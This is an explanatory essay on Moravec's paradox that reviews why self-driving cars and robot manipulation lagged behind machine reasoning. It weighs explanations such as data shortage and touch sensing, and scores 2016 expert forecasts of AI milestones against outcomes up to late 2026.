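The early improvements are the quickest because a few common problems cause most of the failures. Colour cameras, for instance, dealt with the yellow lines at roadworks. Suppose ten problems each occur once every 100 miles. Together they stop the car every ten miles, and engineers see all of them within days. Once those are solved, suppose a thousand rarer problems remain, each occurring once in a million miles. The car still fails every 1,000 miles on average, but solving one problem removes only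 a thousandth of the failures, and engineers may have to drive a million miles to see it once.

Some of these rare cases have been fatal or nearly so. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the software kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. The safety driver was looking away. In 2023 a car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over, which is usually the right response to a collision. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later abandoned the service.

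Proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes longer as the car gets safer. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, *r*, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% after about 250 million miles, when *rn* is about 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a death before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was safer than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than eleven years to cover that distance. After any major change to the software, it is uncertain how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

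In 2015 a car from the supplier Delphi also crossed America, doing 99% of its own driving over 3,400 miles, only slightly more than RALPH's 98.2% twenty years before. The Associated Press (2015) reported that bright sun and rain still hampered the car's cameras, but radar provided a backup. The comparison understates the progress, because RALPH only steered, and it shows why such percentages are a poor guide to how close a car is to needing no driver.

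A mail-sorting machine can leave an envelope it can't read reliably to a clerk, but a self-driving car has to handle unclear situations while it is moving. The closest it can come is to slow down or stop and get advice from a person, as driverless taxis now routinely do.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo operated in 14 cities at the start of September, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. In October, Waymo opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported a further expansion in Nashville, Orlando and three parts of California. In China, Baidu had reached about 250,000 driverless rides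 a week by late 2025.

The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed its data for July to September:

| Waymo in California | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million, including 1.53 million in September |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles without a passenger | 47.9% |
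| Stops with remote help | 161,824, or about one every 206 miles |
| Collisions | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

Rides in September were up 50% on a year earlier. The collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, while most minor bumps are never reported to the police, so the rate looks high beside the two crashes per million miles that police record for human drivers.

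Self-driving cars do better than human drivers in comparisons that count the same kinds of crash. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about injuries, but by the calculation above, 56.7 million miles is too few to compare death rates. At its current rate, the Californian fleet alone covers 250 million miles in less than two years.

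The service depends on the remote helpers, although they do not steer the cars or prevent sudden crashes. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle dark signals, but many sent requests for confirmation, faster than staff could answer them. Stalled cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

The cars also drive only in areas the company has prepared. Brooks's fifty-city forecast is still open, but Waymo would have to more than triple the number of cities it operates in by the end of 2027 to refute it.

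Starting on motorways proved harder than Dickmanns had expected. They are visually simpler than city streets, but stopping in the fast lane is dangerous, while a car that can't interpret its surroundings on a city street can usually stop without much danger. Waymo carried the public on city streets for five years before offering freeway trips in late 2025. It withdrew those trips for more than two months in 2026 and began gradually restoring them at the end of July.

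## Why were perception and motor skill hard to automate?

Researchers have proposed at least seven reasons why perception and motor skill were so hard to automate. Rare situations, for example, explain much of the delay in self-driving cars, but not why a program in 1973 could not find a cup on a cluttered desk. Several of the reasons could be true at once, so it helps to ask what we would expect to see if each were the main one. The most useful evidence comes from an image-recognition contest in 2012 and tests of robots in 2026.

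### Too little computing power

If early computers were too slow to see, as Moravec calculated, perceptual tasks should have become possible once fast computers were cheap. Object recognition roughly followed this pattern, but housework has not. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, counting one operation each time one of its roughly 100 trillion synapses fires. An H100, an AI chip from 2022, is about as fast. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so on this estimate the brain's entire training takes at most 10²⁵ operations. Erdil thinks training the leading AI models of 2024 had already taken more.

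These figures are rough because nobody knows how much computation one firing corresponds to. Still, they suggest that a general lack of computing power is a poor explanation for why today's robots are clumsy.

Speed matters in a narrower way, because a robot has to act in time. Google's RT-2, an early vision-language-action model built in 2023, turns a camera picture and a written instruction into movements for a robot's arm. Williams (2026) recalls in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that RT-2's largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model OpenAI released in September 2026, pauses for seconds between movements.

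### A long evolutionary head start

Moravec argued that old skills are hard to copy because natural selection has had longer to refine them. Erdil finds this explanation inadequate because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that an old skill is hard to copy only if it also brought a large reproductive advantage throughout its history, which communication did not, because communicating well is of little use when nobody else can.

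The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but nobody can measure past selection directly, so the theory is easy to adjust after the fact. Erdil suggests measuring it indirectly, by how much people differ in ability. By this measure, machines should master mathematics before walking, because nearly everyone walks well, while one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another.

The genome is also too small for evolution to have written a person's skills into the brain in advance. Storing the strength of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, or two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. (Erdil puts it at 400.) Even if every letter described the brain, the genome would be about 130,000 times too small to store its connections. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout,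 its way of learning, some instincts and the body. If evolution gave people an advantage over machines, it was probably an ability to learn to see and move from little experience.

The order in which machines gained these skills also fits poorly with the idea that skills which evolved earlier are harder to automate. Vision is far older than language, but programs could name the objects in photographs about as well as people by 2015, years before they could write fluently. Legs are far older than hands, but robot dogs that climb stairs went on general sale in 2020, while dexterous robot hands are still not generally available. Evolutionary age may help explain why machines could reason before they could do housework, but it is a poor predictor of which perceptual and motor skills they gained first.

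### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a friend's face without being able to describe how, so they can't give a programmer the rules. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. The idea resembles Dreyfus's view of skill.

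If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, a task's difficulty would depend on whether people can explain how they do it, not on whether it involves the body. Autor accordingly put persuasion and creative problem solving alongside cleaning among the tasks that computers did badly. The board game Go fits this view. Strong players often can't say why a move is good, and a program beat one of the best of them only in 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory at chess. But Go also has many more possible moves than chess, which makes it harder to search.

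Tacit knowledge should stop being an obstacle once machines can learn from examples. It did for Go, translation, writing and naming objects, but not for cleaning a kitchen, so something else must make that hard to automate.

### Pictures that fit more than one scene

A camera flattens a solid world, and many different scenes can produce the same picture. In a simple pinhole camera, the width of an object's image is

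x = fX/Z

where X is the object's width, Z is its distance, and f is the distance from the pinhole to the film. Take f as 2 centimetres. A cup 8 centimetres wide and 1 metre away makes an image 0.16 centimetres wide. So does a bucket of the same shape that is 32 centimetres wide and 4 metres away, because multiplying X and Z by the same number leaves x unchanged. Brightness is ambiguous too. Grey paper that reflects 20% of strong light can look exactly like white paper that reflects 80% of light a quarter as strong.

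A faster computer can't recover information that is missing from a picture. The program needs another view, a different sensor or an assumption about what the world is usually like. Sensors that measure distance directly do help, but driverless cars had lasers that did this long before they could operate without a driver, which suggests that ambiguity in the picture wasn't the main problem.

People also have to interpret ambiguous images, and they usually succeed, even with one eye closed. Ambiguity explains why simple programs failed, but it does not show that machines could not learn the assumptions needed to resolve it.

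### What changed in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers downloaded from the web and paid people online to label. In its yearly contest, programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. They then made five guesses at the category of each new picture, and an error meant that all five were wrong.

The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%. The 2012 runner-up had 26.2%, so methods based on hand-designed features were making little progress. The 2012 winners, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, got 15.3% with neural networks. Their entry averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on additional pictures. An average of five networks trained without those pictures got 16.4%, and a single one got 18.2%.

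Each network had five layers that applied small feature detectors across the whole picture, followed by three layers that combined the results into a score for each category. The design was much like that of the digit reader Bell Labs built in 1989, but each network had about 160 times as many training pictures and thousands of times as many adjustable values. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for computer games.

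More computing power and data were both necessary. The training would have taken thousands of years on 1970s computers. Even 1.2 million pictures were too few for a network of this size, which tended to memorise them, so the program also trained on shifted and mirrored copies. But the runner-up could use the same contest pictures, so data alone did not produce the improvement. A learning method that could use the added computing power and data was just as important.

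The result is strong evidence that the lack of written rules had been a serious obstacle, because nobody gave the network a description of a cat. However, Brooks points out in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the network's designers built in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced this design in the 1970s, inspired by studies of the brains of cats and monkeys.

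### The shortage of robot data

Nobody had a collection like ImageNet for robot movements. A photograph of someone folding a towel does not record how far each joint turned or how hard the fingers pressed. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) describes teleoperation, the most common way to get such data. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the pictures and the robot's movements, and a network then learns to predict the next movement. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and much of what they record is unusable. By comparison, Potter cites an estimate that 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of usable text already exist.

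Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large model of text and images. The largest set of robot data at the time held about one year's worth. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 10,000 to 20,000 hours of data for leading robot models, which is still only one to two years.

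Other estimates differ widely, mainly because they compare different things. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) puts a widely used collection of robot recordings at about 1/200,000 of the text used to train language models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) compares ten trillion text tokens with about a billion samples that include actions, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The roboticist Sergey Levine prefers to compare robot data with the datasets for models that handle several kinds of input. That narrows the gap to between tenfold and a hundredfold, according to Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, published by an investment firm.

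If a lack of data were the main obstacle, robots should first learn the skills for which data is easiest to get, however long ago those skills evolved. Goldberg explains that robots can practise walking, flying and backflips in simulation, which supplies as much data as they need. Simulations of handling objects are much less reliable, because handling depends on tiny contact areas, small deformations and changing friction. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. The shortage of data, unlike evolutionary age, therefore explains why robots learned to walk before they learned to use their hands.

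Goldberg warns that closing the data gap would take 100,000 years at current rates, but this assumes that robots keep collecting about one robot-year of data per year. Ten thousand robots working day and night would need ten years. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* likewise proposes larger fleets and more simulation. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, although data from sorting packages is of little use for training a robot to do laundry.

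Hours are also a poor measure of what a robot can learn. 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026) reports a discussion in which Peng Pai of the Chinese robot company Coowa said that 100 kilometres on an empty road might teach a model almost nothing. He said a single plastic bag near a busy market could teach it more, because laser sensors and cameras may give conflicting readings about whether the bag is an obstacle.

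Videos of people could supply part of what is missing. Goldberg doubts that programs will be able to extract precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. But Jaimin (2026), in *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, describes an NVIDIA experiment in which performance rose steadily with the amount of first-person video, up to 20,854 hours. Web pictures also help, mainly with recognition. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that training the robot model π0.5 without web data hardly affected its performance on familiar tasks but made it worse with unfamiliar kinds of object.

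The best argument against blaming a lack of data alone is that children learn more from a similar amount of experience. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that a seven-year-old can open unfamiliar drawers and catch flying toys after learning with a single body. Robot models still fail at such tasks after training on more than a million recorded attempts from dozens of robots. A seven-year-old has been awake for perhaps 30,000 hours, not much longer than the recordings behind the leading robot models. Machines are therefore short of data because they learn inefficiently. This partly supports the revised evolutionary explanation, in which people inherit a good way of learning.

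### Unforeseen situations and costly mistakes

A robot must respond continuously to unfamiliar objects and unknown friction, with incomplete information, and it can't start again after a mistake. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that these conditions make physical action a different kind of problem from those that current AI handles well.

If these conditions were the main obstacle, machines should take over a skill early where people control the situation and mistakes do little harm. Mail sorting and driving fit this prediction well. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out, but few families would keep a robot that dropped glasses that often.

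Chatbots also work in an open domain, since anyone can ask them anything, but a user can often ignore or correct a bad answer. The consequences of mistakes therefore seem to matter more than the variety of situations. Those consequences explain the delay between demonstration and deployment better than they explain failures in the laboratory, and they can't explain failures in simulation, where mistakes do no physical damage.

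### Hands and touch

Brooks argues that robots will not become dexterous by watching videos, because human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long.

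Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all relied on older technology for recording and replaying sounds, pictures and words. People have no comparable technology for touch, so Brooks thinks the companies that train humanoid robots on video are collecting the wrong data. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, in 2035 at the earliest. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but his argument does not depend on that.

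Robots also control their arms differently from people. Zhang and Deng explain that most robot models specify where the hand should go, and a separate controller pushes it until it gets there. The controller can't distinguish an obstacle from something the robot is meant to touch. A person sliding a rod along a slot lets the walls guide the rod. If an object slips, a reflex tightens the person's grip in about 75 milliseconds, before vision can help.

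Better hardware is hard to make. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

Even so, people can do a lot through robots that give them little or no sense of touch. In Potter's example of teleoperation, a person uses two robot arms to pour water from a pitcher. For two decades, surgeons stitched tissue with remote-controlled instruments that let them feel almost none of the forces involved. If a person can do a task through a robot without touch, the lack of touch is not enough to explain why the same robot fails to do it autonomously.

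### Two tests of robots in 2026

Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested whether robots also fail because they misjudge a situation. They gave five robot models eight tasks in simulated homes, without training them on those tasks. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of them:

| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by clutter | 18.0% |
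| Pick up an object covered by others | 14.0% |
| Take an object out of a closed container | 0% |
| Pick up an object by the appropriate part | 26.6% |
| Stack blocks that must go in order of size | 0.2% |
| Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0.3% |

The near-zero scores are hard to interpret. The ball task, for example, requires a memory of earlier pictures, which the models could not use properly. The results for clutter are more informative. Success fell by more than half when five or more other objects were nearby, mostly because the robots went for the wrong object. When the instruction implied a particular part of an object, such as the handle of a hot pan, the robots chose that part only about half the time, even with very specific prompts.

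Robot models therefore fail at reasoning as well as at execution. Poor hands can't be the main cause here, because Guru and colleagues kept only scenes that a planning program with full knowledge of them could solve using the same simulated arm and two-fingered gripper. The planner's score of 100% follows from this selection. Guru and colleagues suspect the training data, because models with quite different designs failed in similar ways. All had done their final training on the same collection of recordings, which rarely includes such situations.

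The tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest what happens when a robot gets a better reasoner. Astra controlled robot arms by specifying gripper positions, and Williams reports that it briefly ranked first on a robotics benchmark, ahead of specialised models. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Brooks would expect this difference, because the puzzle piece needs precise contact while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

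*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a larger evaluation on 12 benchmarks and 8 physical robot setups. On the benchmarks, Astra could study examples and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On physical robots, however, examples were expensive to collect, and allowing extra time was not a realistic way to raise the success rate. The report concludes that Astra is largely competent at controlling robots but not yet practical.

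Astra provides less clear evidence about the role of data because accounts of its training differ. 虎嗅网 reports that it works without specialised robot training, but Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that its training included first-person videos of people and recordings of teleoperated robots. If Vedder is right, Astra supports the view that more of the right data produces more skill. Vedder calls robot learning "science rich and data poor" and expects it to develop as language models did, first through broad imitation and then through trial and error in simulations based on real scenes.

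### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Naming objects in photographs, 2012 | Walking before handling | Long wait for driverless cars | Poor household skills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Fits | Does not fit | Fits in part | Only for slow reactions |
| Evolutionary age | Poor fit: came before fluent writing | Does not fit: walking is older | Poor fit: driving is new | Fits |
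| Tacit knowledge | Fits | Does not fit: both are tacit | Fits in part | Does not fit robots that learn |
| Missing data | Fits | Fits | Fits in part | Fits in part |
| Ambiguous pictures | Fits in part | Fits in part | Poor fit: lasers measured distance | Fits in part |
| Open domains and costly mistakes | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Fits deployment, not simulation |
| Bodies and touch | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Fits precise contact |

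The idea that a skill's evolutionary age predicts how hard it is to automate fits the record worst. The record also weakens computing power and tacit knowledge as explanations for the limits of today's robots, although both were serious obstacles before 2012. A lack of data fits the widest range of cases, but the comparison with a child shows that better learning methods could make the shortage matter much less. Poor touch sensing is probably a major obstacle for jobs such as fitting parts together, but more touch sensors would not stop a robot from reaching for the wrong cup.

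## Did Moravec's paradox predict which tasks would fall first?

Moravec's paradox has held so far for manual skill, but it has failed for vision since 2012, and it doesn't fit driving or running well either. The usual examples, such as a computer that wins at chess and a robot that can't fold a shirt, hide this because people tend to choose them after seeing the results. A fair test needs a list of tasks drawn up beforehand.

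### The tasks that nobody mentions

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, are easy for both people and computers. Others, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts, are hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss the easy ones because they are dull, or the hard ones because there is little progress to report. They mostly discuss tasks like football, which is easy for people but hard for machines, and searching the web, which is hard for people but easy for machines.

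Suppose 400 tasks are divided evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, so a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if we leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines.

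This objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox, that whatever people find hard is easy for machines. It is weaker against what Moravec wrote, because he compared adult reasoning with a one-year-old's perception and mobility. That comparison could be correct even if thousands of other tasks were easy for both people and machines. But the examples on each side still have to come from someone who wasn't trying to make the paradox look true.

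### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, contains a suitable list of 32 milestones. In May and June 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year, if it chose to. About a fifth of those invited replied, 352 people, and each milestone went to a few dozen of them.

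The list is not a perfect answer to Narayanan, because it contains only things that AI could not yet do, which excludes tasks that are easy for both. It does include some that looked hard for both, such as writing a bestseller. Only three of the 32 milestones require a body, and two test advanced mathematical reasoning:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
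| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years | Start of 2022 | Not met: nearly five years late so far |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 years | Late 2024 | No known demonstration: about two years late so far |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years | Early 2028 | Speed demonstrated in April 2026: about two years early |
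| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 years | Early 2050 | Demonstrated in late 2025: about 24 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 43.4 years | Late 2059 | Proofs in 2026: about 33 years early |

The respondents expected laundry to be one of the first milestones to fall. Only poker and the video game Angry Birds had shorter medians.

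The Putnam is a contest for university students in North America, with 12 problems worth 120 points. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 on the previous year's problems. The best student had scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have been exposed to solutions. But within weeks the American company Axiom reported that its system had solved all 12 problems from the new contest, though not all of them in the time that students get.

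The running milestone was reached a few months later. In April 2026 a robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, compared with about 57 for the human world record. At that pace it would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run that distance. The race was longer than the one the survey described, and the robots did not compete directly with elite runners, but the result leaves little doubt that the milestone has been met.

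AI then began to prove important new theorems rapidly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, was proved with AI in November 2026. People had posed these problems, but the milestone also requires the machine to generate the theorems, and it is harder to score whether AI has done that.

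### Counting the pairs

Pairing each of the three physical milestones with each of the two mathematical ones gives six comparisons. If Moravec's paradox is a reliable guide, the mathematical milestone should come first in all six. It came first in five, and the exception was running, which was achieved shortly before the wave of new proofs. The respondents had expected all three physical tasks to come before either mathematical one, so they ordered only that pair correctly.

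The five-to-one score overstates how well the paradox predicted the order. Four of the six comparisons depend on the same fact, that robots are still clumsy with their hands, and the Putnam milestone came only about five months before the race milestone. If the research milestone requires thinking up the theorems, it may still be unmet, leaving two of the comparisons undecided.

Including driving would also change the score. Driving was not one of the 32 milestones, but the respondents separately estimated that machines would be able to replace truck drivers in about 11 years. Driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020. Counting them as a fourth physical task adds two comparisons, and the paradox is wrong and the respondents are right in both. The paradox is then right in five of the eight comparisons and the respondents in three.

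The respondents were not bad forecasters in general. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that they had expected nine milestones to be met by March 2023 and that ten had been. He gave them a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. Levermore also found that their forecasts would have scored worse if all the dates had been 1.5 times as far away or 1.5 times as close.

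The respondents had a fair idea of how fast AI would progress overall, but they did much worse on the tasks that matter here. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would manage each task within ten years, by mid-2026. The median estimates were 55% for laundry, 58% for LEGO and 5% for the Putnam. AI had managed only the Putnam by then, so the Brier score for these three is (0.55² + 0.58² + 0.95²) / 3, or about 0.51, twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

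In late 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put 18 of the same milestones to a new group of researchers. They asked when each would be "achieved and made public", a stricter test than being feasible, and allowed specialised hardware for LEGO. The median ten-year chance for the Putnam was now 50%, which corrected much of the earlier mistake about mathematics, but for laundry it had risen further, to 80%. The new forecasts run to 2029, so they could still prove correct.

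Researchers may also have misjudged their own work. In 2016 their median estimate for automating the job of an AI researcher was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. For shop assistants it was 10 to 20 years. Neither job has disappeared, so these forecasts can't be scored yet, but the respondents evidently expected handling goods and customers to be automated much sooner than thinking about algorithms.

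Narayanan also argues that the paradox describes what the AI community finds worthwhile to work on. Angry Birds is an example of how interest can affect a result. The respondents expected a program to beat the best human players at new levels within three years, but none had done so by early 2022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may already have been feasible and that no large company had tried, though the organisers of the yearly contest thought the game was still too hard for existing methods. A lack of interest cannot explain why laundry-folding robots are late, because several companies have spent years trying to build them.

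### Did the order hold in every period?

Moravec based his argument on the programs and robots he knew before 1988, so that period can't test it. Most results from that period fit the argument. In 1961 James Slagle's program at MIT solved 52 of 54 integration problems taken from first-year calculus exams, while no robot could find a cup on a cluttered desk. Erdil contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining every cat in a photograph, which they couldn't do until the 2010s. But there were already exceptions in perception, such as machines that read print, and the successes in reasoning came from closed domains.

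The paradox's predictions for 1988 to 2012 were mostly right in closed domains. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, and in 1997 another beat the world chess champion. Meanwhile, no program could name the objects in ordinary photographs as well as a person could, and the best-selling robot was a vacuum cleaner that could not grasp anything. In open domains, machines could neither see like a small child nor write a decent school essay, so the period doesn't support the idea that adult reasoning in general was easier for them than perception.

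Between 2012 and 2020, machine perception moved ahead of open-ended language and reasoning. Between about 2014 and 2016, programs matched people at comparing faces, naming objects and transcribing telephone conversations. Language models first wrote long stretches of fluent prose around 2019 and 2020, but they still reasoned poorly. In 2021 the best of them solved fewer than one in ten problems from a standard set of secondary-school competition mathematics. Programs also beat top players at Go and poker between 2012 and 2020, which fits the paradox, but both games have fixed rules. Anyone relying on the paradox in 2011 would have expected programs to solve school word problems before they could recognise a dog in a snapshot, but recognition came first.

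Narayanan points out that people used to cite vision as evidence for the paradox and stopped once machine vision improved. If people drop a task from the list of hard ones whenever machines learn to do it, the remaining examples will always seem to confirm the paradox.

Since 2020 the order has reversed again in one respect. Models learned to write, program and do mathematics while robots remained poor at handling objects. Moravec described this pattern, and it now extends to reasoning in open domains. But driverless taxis were carrying the public before any chatbot could hold a useful conversation, and a two-legged robot outran the best human runners before AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Locomotion and driving, both central to what Moravec meant by mobility, therefore advanced before AI had mastered abstract thought.

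### How far apart were the fields in 2025?

The dates when a few tasks were solved are a coarse test of Moravec's paradox, because they don't show partial progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a finer measure called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert 100 minutes.

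In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine sets of tests and data from Tesla's driver-assistance system. In programming, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's system was improving much more slowly. The distance it could drive between failures doubled about every 20 months, which is a factor of 1.5 a year, compared with a factor of eight for a four-month doubling time.

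Reasoning was ahead of tasks that require looking and steering, as the paradox would suggest, but the results for computer use are less clear evidence than they seem. In one of the two test sets, models worked from pictures of the screen, and the designers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. In the other, models could read the text and structure of a web page directly and their horizons were still very short, so poor visual perception can't be the whole explanation.

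Video also fits the paradox badly. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long films, and the length of the film affected their success so little that METR did not calculate a horizon. The Tesla figures describe one company's system, and Waymo was already running driverless cars. None of the comparisons involved a robot arm. METR also warned that people may design tests mainly for skills likely to improve soon, which is the same selection problem that Narayanan raised.

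The lead in software has since grown too large for METR to measure well. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It has not published a similar series for robots.

### Two other attempts to rank tasks

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne proposed a different order. They expected computers to take over most kinds of work except where it required perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence, which they considered bottlenecks to automation. They then estimated how likely it was that each of 702 occupations could be automated, perhaps within a decade or two.

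The prediction was about half right. Grouping perception with manipulation hid the most important difference, which is that machines learned to recognise objects within a few years but still can't handle them reliably. Creativity turned out to be a weak barrier. Models now compose music, illustrate books and find original proofs, though it is less clear whether they match the best artists. The prediction about social intelligence is hard to judge, because chatbots comfort and persuade people every day, but nurses and negotiators are still employed.

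"The Future of Employment" (2013) gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable and mathematicians about 5%, although cooking depends on the kind of manipulation the paper had called a bottleneck to automation. Its forecast runs to 2033 on the longer reading, so cooks may yet lose their jobs to robots, but automation has plainly reached mathematics first.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* treats Frey and Osborne's forecast as overturned by later developments, on the grounds that they thought a task could be automated only if programmers could plan for every contingency. This is a little harsh, because Frey and Osborne did expect programs that learn from large amounts of data to take over work that nobody could reduce to rules. Their mistake was to underestimate how much creative work such programs would be able to do.

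Erdil's ranking from December 2024 has done better so far. He expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected them to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Mathematics and programming have gone as he expected, and machines have not yet replaced plumbers. Management is harder to judge, and Erdil thought that AI would make managers more productive rather than replace them.

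However, this forecast was not very risky, because OpenAI had announced a model with much better results in mathematics and programming a week earlier, and image and music generators were already popular. Two years is also a short time in which to test a claim about plumbers.

Erdil's rule is that machines should first take over the tasks on which people differ most, given equal training. It is more interesting than the ranking because anyone can apply it to other tasks. It also explains the survey's worst mistake rather well. A typical Putnam entrant scores only a few points out of 120 and the best score 90 or more, while most shop employees can learn to fold a shirt quickly. The rule therefore implies that machines should have managed the Putnam before folding shirts, as they did.

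The rule fails for perception. Nearly everyone can recognise a dog, so machines should have learned to do it after essays and algebra, but they learned it before. The rule's predictions also depend on how one measures the gap between people. One reader replied to Erdil that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another calculated that a person of 30 could walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the record, but that a random person given 4.5 times as much thinking time still wouldn't beat a chess champion. The second reader's measure correctly predicts that chess would fall before running. The first reader's measure implies that gymnastics should be fairly easy for machines, and robots did learn backflips years before they could fold a pile of towels at a useful speed.

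### Seeing

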